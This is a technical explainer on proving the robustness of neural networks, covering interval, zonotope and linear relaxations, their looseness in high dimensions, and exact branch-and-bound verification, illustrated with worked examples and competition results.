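# Verifying neural network robustness in spaces of thousands of dimensions

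## What is certified, and what counts as a large space

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a trained network's outputs. Its most studied problem is robustness. A robustness task consists of a network, an input and a set of permitted changes to that input, and the question is whether any of these changes can alter the network's answer. For an image classifier, the input might be a photograph that the network labels correctly, and the permitted changes might be every way of brightening or darkening each pixel by up to 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-level scale. A proof of robustness covers all of these altered photographs, including those never tested.

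The demand for such proofs comes from a weakness that researchers found in the early 2010s. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups. Battista Biggio, who also co-wrote that tutorial, showed with his group that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a computed perturbation to the input. Christian Szegedy's group found that image classifiers misclassified pictures a person could not tell from the originals, and named such pictures adversarial examples. These perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, so tests on ordinary noisy data mostly miss them. Testing against known attacks is also unreliable. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands existing attacks and then fails against a stronger or better-tuned one.

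### The property and its worst case

Write f for the function that the network computes, from n input numbers to m output numbers, and X for the perturbation set, the set of inputs over which a property must hold. The problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state it, is to decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

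where ψ is the property that the output should have. Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, usually work on the negation and look for an x in X at which ψ fails. If no such x exists, the property holds. If one does, it is a counterexample, which is the verification community's usual word for an adversarial example. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) add the caution that a counterexample to the written specification need not look like a genuine error to an expert in the domain.

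X is usually a ball or a box around a single point x₀. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets every coordinate change by up to ε, independently of the others, while an ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A box can also give each coordinate its own range, which suits ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks turn five numbers about the state of the aircraft into a turn advisory. X may also lie in a latent space, the space of a network's internal vectors, and f is then the part of the network after those vectors.

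A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Let y be the class it picks at x₀. The classifier is locally robust on X if y keeps its lead everywhere in X, that is, if the worst-case margin is positive:

m* = min over x in X, and over all classes i ≠ y, of [f_y(x) − f_i(x)] > 0.

Answering the yes-or-no question requires only the sign of m*, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds the subtraction to the network as one extra affine layer. Any method that can bound a network's outputs from below can then be used to attempt the proof.

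A local certificate for one photograph gives no information about the next one, and it does not show that the label is right. Because y is defined as the network's own choice, a network that is confidently wrong at x₀ can be certified to stay wrong throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues note.

### Failed attacks, counterexamples and proofs

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a point in X, takes steps that lower the margin, and moves back into X whenever it leaves. If the margin falls below zero, the attack has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. If the attack ends without finding one, the smallest margin it found is only an upper bound on m*, since an untried point may have a smaller margin. To prove robustness, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all of X. *Faster Verified Explanations for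 Neural Networks* (2025) states that if this bound is strictly positive, the true class scores highest at every point in X and robustness holds.

An attack can miss a counterexample that exists, so a failed search does not prove that a network is robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of 60 tasks from the field's annual competition. In some of them, the proposers hid counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient attacks to find. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, found 45. A deliberately simple baseline tool that relied on PGD found none. The tasks are synthetic and built to defeat this kind of attack, so the ratio does not carry over to ordinary networks.

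Sampling has the same defect. One entrant in the competition, SobolBox, evaluates the network at well-spread points, refines the extremes, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it computed stay within the limits. Its developer describes these positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 image-generation tasks, the organisers counted two of its answers as incorrect.

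### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never declares anything proved is sound but useless. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, and *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) notes that papers often write "complete" when they mean both sound and complete.

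A verifier can return "unknown" as well as "proved" or "counterexample found". Suppose a network's true worst-case margin is 0.3, so the network is robust, but the verifier's lower bound is only −0.4. This bound doesn't prove robustness, and no attack can succeed because no counterexample exists. Another network might have the same lower bound but a true margin of −0.1, with a counterexample that the attack happens to miss. The verifier has to return "unknown" for both networks, so the answer is not even weak evidence of either safety or danger.

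Given enough time, a complete verifier can decide every problem by splitting it into smaller cases, but in practice it runs under a time limit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even for six moderately sized image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each, according to figures that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

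*SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs in the code can make a verifier unsound even if its design is sound. It adds that when one tool claims a proof that no other tool can refute, there is no ready way to test the claim.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers a single input, so researchers summarise a classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test points that it labels correctly and that a method has certified at a stated radius. This is a lower bound on what researchers ultimately want to know, the share of points that are correctly labelled and robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of certification are different properties. Aggressive training may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because an input's distance from the decision boundary has a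 closed formula, but the certified radius is tiny if the margins are small.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as on the network, as two of the six classifiers just mentioned show. Both label CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. The narrower network labels 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%; the wider one reaches 85.37% and 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the narrower network and on 14.33% for the wider one. If all of those images were robust, the true robust accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would rank higher.

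### What "large" can mean

People call a verification problem large for at least five reasons, including these four. The effective input dimension is the number of input coordinates that the task allows to vary, so it depends more on the task than on the network. Parameter count is the number of learned weights. Depth is the number of layers through which a verifier has to carry its bounds. Latent width is the number of values in an internal vector, and it can be huge even in a shallow network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran one test on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose first weight matrix alone takes about 4 GB.

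A less familiar count is the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input can be positive or negative within the perturbation set X. A neuron whose input keeps one sign is linear over X and causes no difficulty. An unstable neuron has a kink inside X, so the verifier has to approximate it or split into cases by the sign of its input. The count depends on X as well as on the weights, and it cannot rise when X shrinks. Networks that compute the same function can have different counts. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

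Parameter count and effective input dimension can rank tasks in opposite orders, as two sets of tasks in the 2026 competition show. One set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its smallest tasks let a single pixel vary. The other uses two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and lets all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image vary by up to 1/255. VGG-16 has at least 1,800 times as many parameters as either transformer, but the effective input dimension of its one-pixel tasks is about a thousand times smaller, or three thousand times if the pixel counts as one number instead of three. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 tasks and 123 of the 200 transformer tasks.

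The comparison is not controlled. The VGG-16 set also includes tasks in which all 150,528 values vary, the transformer set excludes images that a simple method could certify, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the set also excludes images for which adversarial examples had been found, so there were no known counterexamples to check those proofs against. The two sets do show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

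Effective input dimension is not a sufficient guide either. In a third set, on camera movement, 5,376 values vary, yet the best tools proved 93 of the 100 tasks and refuted six. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the ranges are probably narrow enough to leave most neurons stable.

### Distance in many dimensions

An ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius ε allows larger Euclidean changes as the dimension d grows. The points farthest from its center are the corners, where every coordinate has moved by exactly ε. The squared Euclidean length of that change is dε², so its length is ε√d.

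| d | What has this many coordinates | √d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Inputs of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network | 2.2 |
| 784 | An MNIST image: a handwritten digit, 28 × 28 pixels in grey | 28 |
| 3,072 | A CIFAR-10 image: 32 × 32 pixels in three colours | 55 |
| 4,096 | A typical language-model hidden vector, as in Meta's Llama 3 8B | 64 |
| 150,528 | An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours | 388 |

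In high dimension, nearly all of the ball's volume is far from x₀ in Euclidean distance, not only the corners. If each coordinate of the change is drawn uniformly at random between −ε and ε, its average square is ε²/3, so the length of the whole change is almost always close to ε√(d/3), which is 58% of the maximum. The ball has 2^d corners, which is 32 for the collision-avoidance network and a 925-digit number for a CIFAR-10 image. The image has too many corners to check one by one, and for a nonlinear network checking them all would not be enough, since the worst point may lie between corners.

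The factor √d matters most when converting a certificate from one norm to the other. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of a little over two brightness levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same radius covers a third of one level, less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε, although the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre. A certified radius therefore means little without its norm and dimension. The right d for the conversion is the effective input dimension, so if only one colour value can vary, the factor is 1, however many parameters the network has.

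Any method that works in such spaces can be judged by how much computing time and memory a proof takes as each kind of size grows, and by how loose the proof is, meaning how far the proved lower bound falls short of m*. If a method uses a bound that takes little computation but is too loose, it returns "unknown" even when the network is robust. The usual remedy is to split the problem into cases, which can take exponential time.

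## Relaxed bounds and how their looseness grows with width and depth

A verifier that cannot compute the worst-case margin m* exactly can still bound it. It replaces the set of values the network can reach on X with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all of them, and finds the smallest margin there. The larger set also contains values that no permitted input produces, and these can make the bound negative even when the network is robust.

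The methods below treat a network as a chain of affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. A ReLU layer applies the ReLU to each entry of z.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing else. Suppose the values entering an affine layer lie in a box with centre c and radius r, where r lists one radius per coordinate. The values leaving it then lie in a box with

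centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network.

After one affine layer each neuron's limits are exact, because some corner of the input box attains them. The error enters at the next layer, where the method lets all neurons take their extreme values at once. A function with two ReLU neurons is enough to show it:

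f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

This function is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1, so its range is [0, 0.5]. Interval bounds put the first neuron's output in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], which puts f between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound of 1 combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at x ≤ 0.5, but no single x gives both. A verifier using intervals therefore could not prove that f stays below 0.6, although f never exceeds 0.5.

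### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that records some of the dependence between neurons. It consists of all vectors

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1,

where the vectors g are its generators. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same β, so their values move together. An ℓ∞ ball is a zonotope with one generator for each input that varies. Affine layers cause no loss, since c becomes Wc + b and each g becomes Wg.

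An unstable ReLU, whose input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, does cause loss. The zonotope method encloses it between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

The neuron's output is then λz − λl/2, with an error of up to −λl/2 in either direction. This error becomes a new generator, so the number of generators grows as the zonotope passes through the network. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, give a running time proportional to n²qκ, where n is the width of the widest layer, q the number of generators and κ the number of layers. An ordinary run of the network takes time proportional to n²κ.

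In the example, λ is 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second. The terms in x cancel because 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, and the remaining terms bound f within [−0.5, 0.75]. This interval is still too wide, but narrower than [−1, 1].

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

The two lines around an unstable ReLU need not be parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly, which separate groups published in 2018 and 2019, keep the upper line and let the lower one have any slope α between 0 and 1:

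αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this freedom gives better verification results than the parallel lines.

To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN works backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. Where an unstable neuron has a positive weight in this sum, CROWN replaces it with its lower line. Where the weight is negative, it uses the upper line, since a larger output then makes the sum smaller. It replaces stable neurons by z or by zero. The result is a linear expression in the z values, and substituting z = Wx + b turns it into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these steps back to the input leaves an expression a·x + d, whose minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is

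a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a takes the place of ‖a‖₁.

The lines require limits l and u for every hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic can compute them quickly. Tighter limits require a separate backward pass for each neuron, and the total time then grows as n³κ², so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight.

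In the example, the upper bound on f uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|. This is 1 at α = 0, no better than the interval bound, and 3 at α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.25, gives 0.75. It is also the slope the zonotope required, though the two don't always match. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for such slopes by gradient steps. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

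*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a slightly larger network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. Its output ranges over [−33, 18.9]. Intervals give [−56, 32], which is 70% wider than the true range, and CROWN gives about [−42, 24.3], which is 28% wider.

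### The effect of width on intervals

A calculation with random weights shows how quickly the error of interval bounds grows with width, which is hard to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has L affine layers of n neurons each, with no ReLUs between them. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, which keeps the typical size of the values steady from layer to layer. Every input can vary by up to r.

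The interval formula gives each neuron after one layer a radius of r times the sum of the absolute values of its n weights. These absolute values average √(2/(πn)), so their sum is close to √(2n/π). Each further layer multiplies the radius by the same factor, so the interval radius after L layers is (√(2n/π))^L r. The exact radius can be found by multiplying the L matrices together first. The entries of the product also have variance close to 1/n, so the exact radius of each output is close to √(2n/π) r, however many layers there are. The interval radius is therefore too large by a factor of about (√(2n/π))^(L−1).

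| Width n | Growth per layer | Too loose after 3 layers | Too loose after 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4 | 41 times | 1,700 times |
| 512 | 18 | 330 times | 110,000 times |
| 4,096 | 51 | 2,600 times | 6.8 million times |

The cause is the same as in the two-neuron example. At a width of 4,096, a change to the input can move the first neuron of the next layer by 51r, but only if every coordinate of the change has the same sign as that neuron's corresponding weight. Those signs are unrelated to the other neurons' weights, so the same change moves a typical other neuron by only about r. The interval box still includes the point where all 4,096 neurons have moved by 51r, and the following layer's bounds are computed from that box.

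Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact for this network. They combine the matrices before taking absolute values, so they use |W_L⋯W₁|, whereas interval bounds use |W_L|⋯|W₁|. In a real network, any looseness in zonotopes and linear bounds comes from the nonlinearities.

Trained networks differ from this model because their weights are not independent, their ReLUs block some of the growth, and a neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it. With 3 × 3 patches and 64 channels, it has 576 inputs, for which the factor is 19. Training can also push the weights towards values that intervals bound well. The figure of 2,600 therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how loose the bounds will be for any particular trained network. Fingerhut and colleagues encountered the same mechanism when they built networks with non-negative weights, in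 which nothing cancels. They scaled the initial weights by 1/n because, at the usual 1/√n scale, the sums would have grown by a factor of √n per layer.

### The effect of depth on linear bounds

For an unstable neuron, the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). If the limits are −u and u, the gap is u/2, so it is proportional to the width of the neuron's interval. Loose limits in an early layer widen the intervals in later layers, which enlarges the gaps there and can make stable neurons unstable. Salman and colleagues say this recursion causes looseness that may be serious in very deep networks.

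Fingerhut and colleagues measured how loose the bounds were on small networks trained to reproduce a wavy function of one variable. They divided the width of the computed output range by the width of the range observed in samples. As depth increased from two to eight layers, this ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.44 for zonotopes and from 1.07 to 1.26 for CROWN. For α-CROWN it never exceeded 1.004, but at eight layers α-CROWN took 4.3 seconds per input interval, about 80 times as long as CROWN.

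They also fed a network's output back into it, which acts like adding layers. The network predicted the fluid levels in two connected tanks one step ahead. With eight layers, the median width of the zonotope passed a million after eleven steps, while the levels the network actually predicted drew closer together. With three layers, the zonotope was only 4.3 times too wide after 33 steps. Both sequences amount to roughly 90 to 100 layers, so total depth alone does not explain the difference. The eight-layer runs also varied greatly, and in 19 of 60 the width stayed below 10.

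### The convex relaxation barrier

All the linear methods so far relax one neuron at a time, and Salman and colleagues studied how tight such methods can be. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest convex set that uses only the limits l and u is the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line. A verifier that encloses every neuron in its triangle and solves the resulting linear program exactly obtains the best bound that any of these methods can reach. Some groups had instead used the dual, a companion optimisation problem whose solutions also bound m*. Salman and colleagues proved that dual methods have the same limit for ReLU and other common activation functions, and named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

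In the two-neuron example the limit is 0.75. The optimised slope already reaches it, and no better choice of lines would help.

To measure how much this matters in practice, they solved the full set of linear programs for several image classifiers, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One network for reading handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on PGD attacks. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, a fast approximate method gave it a certified accuracy of 28.7%. Solving every linear program raised this only to 38.4%, while an exact solver with an hour per image reached 65.6%, so the barrier accounts for at least 27 percentage points. For a network of the same shape whose training had included a relaxed bound, the three methods gave 81.7%, 82.8% and 85.6%, which reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

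They also compared certified radii with the smallest successful attacks, on ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. A better attack might have narrowed these gaps, so the ratios are upper limits on the looseness.

The theorem holds for networks of any size, but it covers only a verifier that relaxes each neuron once, without splitting the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN combines such splitting with optimised linear bounds. The measurements come from networks that are tiny by present standards.

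### Relaxing neurons together

A verifier can also pass the barrier by using facts about several neurons at once. In the example, write y₁ for ReLU(x) and y₂ for ReLU(x − 0.5). The two outputs never differ by more than 0.5, so y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5. Since y₂ is never negative,

f = (y₁ − y₂) − y₂ ≤ 0.5,

which is the true maximum. Neither neuron's triangle contains this information, because it concerns the pair.

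Constraints of this kind, called multi-neuron relaxations, are linear inequalities over the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons. Choosing the groups is difficult because a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, write that earlier methods either compute such bounds for every neuron, solve integer programs, or can start only after the verifier has split the problem. Their method instead selects a few neurons, using the rules by which verifiers usually decide where to split, and relaxes the rest one at a time. In the verifier Marabou, it solved 49% more queries than the unmodified tool and took 17% less time. The networks were fully connected digit classifiers and the comparison was with other methods inside Marabou, so the result does not show how much the method would help in a faster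 tool or on a large network.

A verifier can tighten the relaxation of even a single neuron by considering the separate inputs to its weighted sum. The larger of two numbers s and t is t + ReLU(s − t). If both lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives ReLU(s − t) ≤ (s − t + 1)/2, and the bound on the larger number is 1.5. But s is at most 1, so ReLU(s − t) is also at most 1 − t, and the bound drops to 1, the true maximum. The triangle bound is looser because it uses only the range of s − t. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on a tightened single-neuron relaxation and reports that its fast version beat the strongest possible method within the barrier.

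Semidefinite relaxations need more computation. They add variables for the products of neuron values, arranged in a matrix with a row and a column for each neuron, and so capture interactions that linear constraints on single neurons leave out. In practice, the solver can fail. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, applied a linear and a semidefinite verifier to one digit classifier. Attacks had shown that at most 48% of the inputs were robust. The linear verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and the semidefinite one certified 22% in 156 minutes. Running the linear verifier first, and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs, certified 36% in 72 minutes. These percentages are consistent only if the two verifiers certified almost entirely different inputs. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, and that the network's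 training matched neither verifier.

### What intervals cannot prove on any network

Looseness depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function. The example can also take the form

f(x) = [0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))] − ReLU(x − 0.5),

which has the same value for every x. Intervals now place the bracket in [0, 0.5] and the last term in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The upper bound is exact, without any change to the method. Perhaps, then, every classification task has some network that intervals can handle.

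Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that networks that interval analysis can bound accurately can approximate any continuous function, a counterpart of the classical universal approximation theorem. Zi Wang and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough, but that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard.

Interval arithmetic can fail when a task allows no approximation. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with a negative label for the outer two and a positive one for the middle. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier would keep each label up to a distance of 1. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but there is no ReLU network, of any architecture, for which intervals prove it at every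 radius below 1.

The proof uses the points where the label changes, −1 and 1. A continuous function f that is positive between them and negative just outside must equal zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some smaller interval strictly between them has interval bounds that include that output. Here the output is zero, so for some interval inside (−1, 1) the method cannot prove that f is positive.

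A second theorem also covers radii smaller than the full one, but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot prove robustness at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. This means the proof fails for nine or more points at half the full radius, and for 25 or more at a tenth.

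Both results concern a single input variable, so interval analysis can fail even in one dimension. Mirman and colleagues offer them as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of image classifiers. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because it shows intervals failing only when the balls around neighbouring points nearly touch, and image benchmarks normally use much smaller radii. The second theorem covers small radii, but it doesn't apply to networks with many hidden layers, which are the kind used in practice.

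### Mixed-monotone networks and the number of varying inputs

Fingerhut and colleagues chose the network's form in advance so that bounds would be easy to compute. Their mixed-monotone network is a difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two subnetworks with only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Raising any input can never lower the output of either subnetwork. If the inputs range from a lowest corner p to a highest corner q, the output therefore lies between

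Φ₊(p) − Φ₋(q) and Φ₊(q) − Φ₋(p).

Evaluating both subnetworks at two corners is enough to compute the bounds, at any width or depth. Interval propagation gives the same bounds on these networks because, without negative weights, all neurons in a subnetwork reach their maximum at one corner and their minimum at the other. Only the final subtraction loosens the bounds.

How much the function rises and falls sets a minimum for that loss. In one dimension, the bounds must be at least as far apart as the sum of all the rises and falls over the interval. The example rises by 0.5 and falls by 0.5, so the smallest possible width for such a difference is 1. The rewritten form attains this width, but the true range is 0.5 wide. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the bounds to the training objective. On the wavy function, this cut the ratio of computed to sampled width from 1.82 to 1.004 without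 loss of accuracy. The method applies only to networks of this form, and they tested it on small regression tasks, not on classifiers.

The same experiments measured how zonotope bounds loosen as the number of inputs grows. The networks learned a function that depends strongly on two inputs and only slightly on the average of the rest. In one setting all inputs varied by up to 0.5, and in the other only the two important ones did. The zonotope figures are for ordinary networks that learned the same function, and each entry is again the ratio of computed to sampled width.

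| Inputs | Zonotopes, all inputs vary | Zonotopes, two inputs vary | Mixed-monotone, all inputs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.045 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.050 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 1.52 | 1.073 |
| 50 | 152* | 2.42* | 1.105 |
| 100 | 360* | 2.60* | 1.167 |

The asterisks mark settings in which at least one of the five trained networks fitted the function poorly. Fingerhut and colleagues say they do not use such settings to compare methods, although their main text quotes the figure of 360 without this warning. Sampling also inflates the ratios, especially in high dimensions. For a linear function of 100 inputs with random weights, the 800 samples they drew would typically cover only about a quarter of the true range, which is far too small an effect to account for a ratio of 360.

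The zonotopes hardly loosened up to 20 inputs, where the networks fitted well. The jump at 50 inputs coincides with poor fit, so the table does not show how fast zonotopes loosen with dimension. But poor fit alone does not produce the jump, because at 100 inputs the networks in both zonotope columns fit poorly, yet the ratio is 2.60 when two inputs vary and 360 when all of them do. Looseness depended on the effective input dimension. A network with 100 inputs was almost as easy to bound as one with two inputs if 98 of them stayed fixed.

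## Exact verification and its exponential cost

When a relaxation is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, bound each case separately and keep the lowest bound. Each case covers a smaller set of inputs, which usually leaves fewer neurons unstable and makes the relaxation tighter. A complete verifier keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

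The two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], has a true maximum of 0.5, while the best relaxation of single neurons gives 0.75. Suppose the verifier cuts the interval at x = 0. On [−1, 0] both neurons output zero, so f is zero. On [0, 1] the first neuron outputs x. The second is still unstable, with limits −0.5 and 0.5, and its lower line with slope 0.5 gives

f(x) ≤ x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5.

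Its upper line gives f(x) ≥ x − 2 × 0.5x = 0. One cut has made both bounds exact, although a neuron remains unstable.

A badly placed cut helps less. If the verifier cuts at x = −0.5 instead, both neurons stay unstable on [−0.5, 1], and the best upper bound there is about 0.67. To prove that f stays below 0.6, the verifier would have to cut again.

### Searching through the signs of neurons

A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating separately the case where the neuron's input is positive, which makes it active, and the case where the input is negative, which makes it inactive. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear, and the verifier can solve that case exactly with a linear program. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, sign patterns, so a practical verifier can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

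*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verifies ReLU networks with an SMT solver, a program that combines a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Its arithmetic procedure extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output and at first lets them disagree. It repairs the disagreements one by one and splits on a neuron only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the other neurons, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. Their program used floating-point arithmetic with checks on the rounding error, so they did not claim that its proofs were strictly sound.

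Marabou, a later verifier from the same line of work, can also store sign patterns it has found to be impossible. In the example, the first neuron cannot be inactive while the second is active, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a conflict remains valid for every smaller perturbation set. A search for the largest certified radius can therefore reuse conflicts from larger balls when it tests smaller ones. This reuse made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

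Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. For an unstable neuron with input z, output y and limits l < 0 < u, the encoding adds a binary variable b and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces the neuron's output y to equal its input z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum y lies on the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the convex relaxation barrier and closes the remaining gap by branching on the binary variables.

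General-purpose solvers did poorly at first. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. It answered three within a second and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after computing tight bounds with α-CROWN.

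For larger networks, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound with linear bounds. The earlier formula for these bounds minimises a linear expression over the whole ball, so it does not use the assumption that defines a case, such as z ≤ 0 for some neuron. β-CROWN, published in 2021, adds a term βz to the margin, with β ≥ 0. When z ≤ 0, this term cannot be positive, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and the verifier searches for good values by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes α. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once without solving a linear program for each.

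### Splitting inputs or neurons

In the one-dimensional example, the cut at x = 0 halves the input range and fixes the sign of the first neuron. With more inputs, these are different operations. An input split halves the range of one coordinate, while a neuron split divides the perturbation set along the surface where z = 0, which usually depends on many coordinates.

Splitting the range of each of d inputs in half gives 2^d boxes, which is 32 for ACAS Xu and about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting on k unstable neurons gives at most 2^k cases, regardless of d. A verifier rarely needs to check all of these boxes or cases, because it stops dividing each one once its bound is good enough.

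Splitting the range of one input also tightens the bound less when there are many inputs. The linear bound on the margin contains the term ε‖a‖₁, which adds up the effects of all coordinates. If every coordinate has the same effect, halving the range of one of them reduces this term by 10% for five inputs and by 0.016% for 3,072.

Input splitting therefore suits control tasks, in which a few physical quantities such as speed and angle vary over wide ranges. Wide ranges tend to make many neurons unstable, but d stays small. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier cuts the box along its longest edge, or one that a scoring rule selects, bounds every piece, and uses the lowest bound as the certificate. After enough cuts, the pieces are so small that the linear bounds are often tight.

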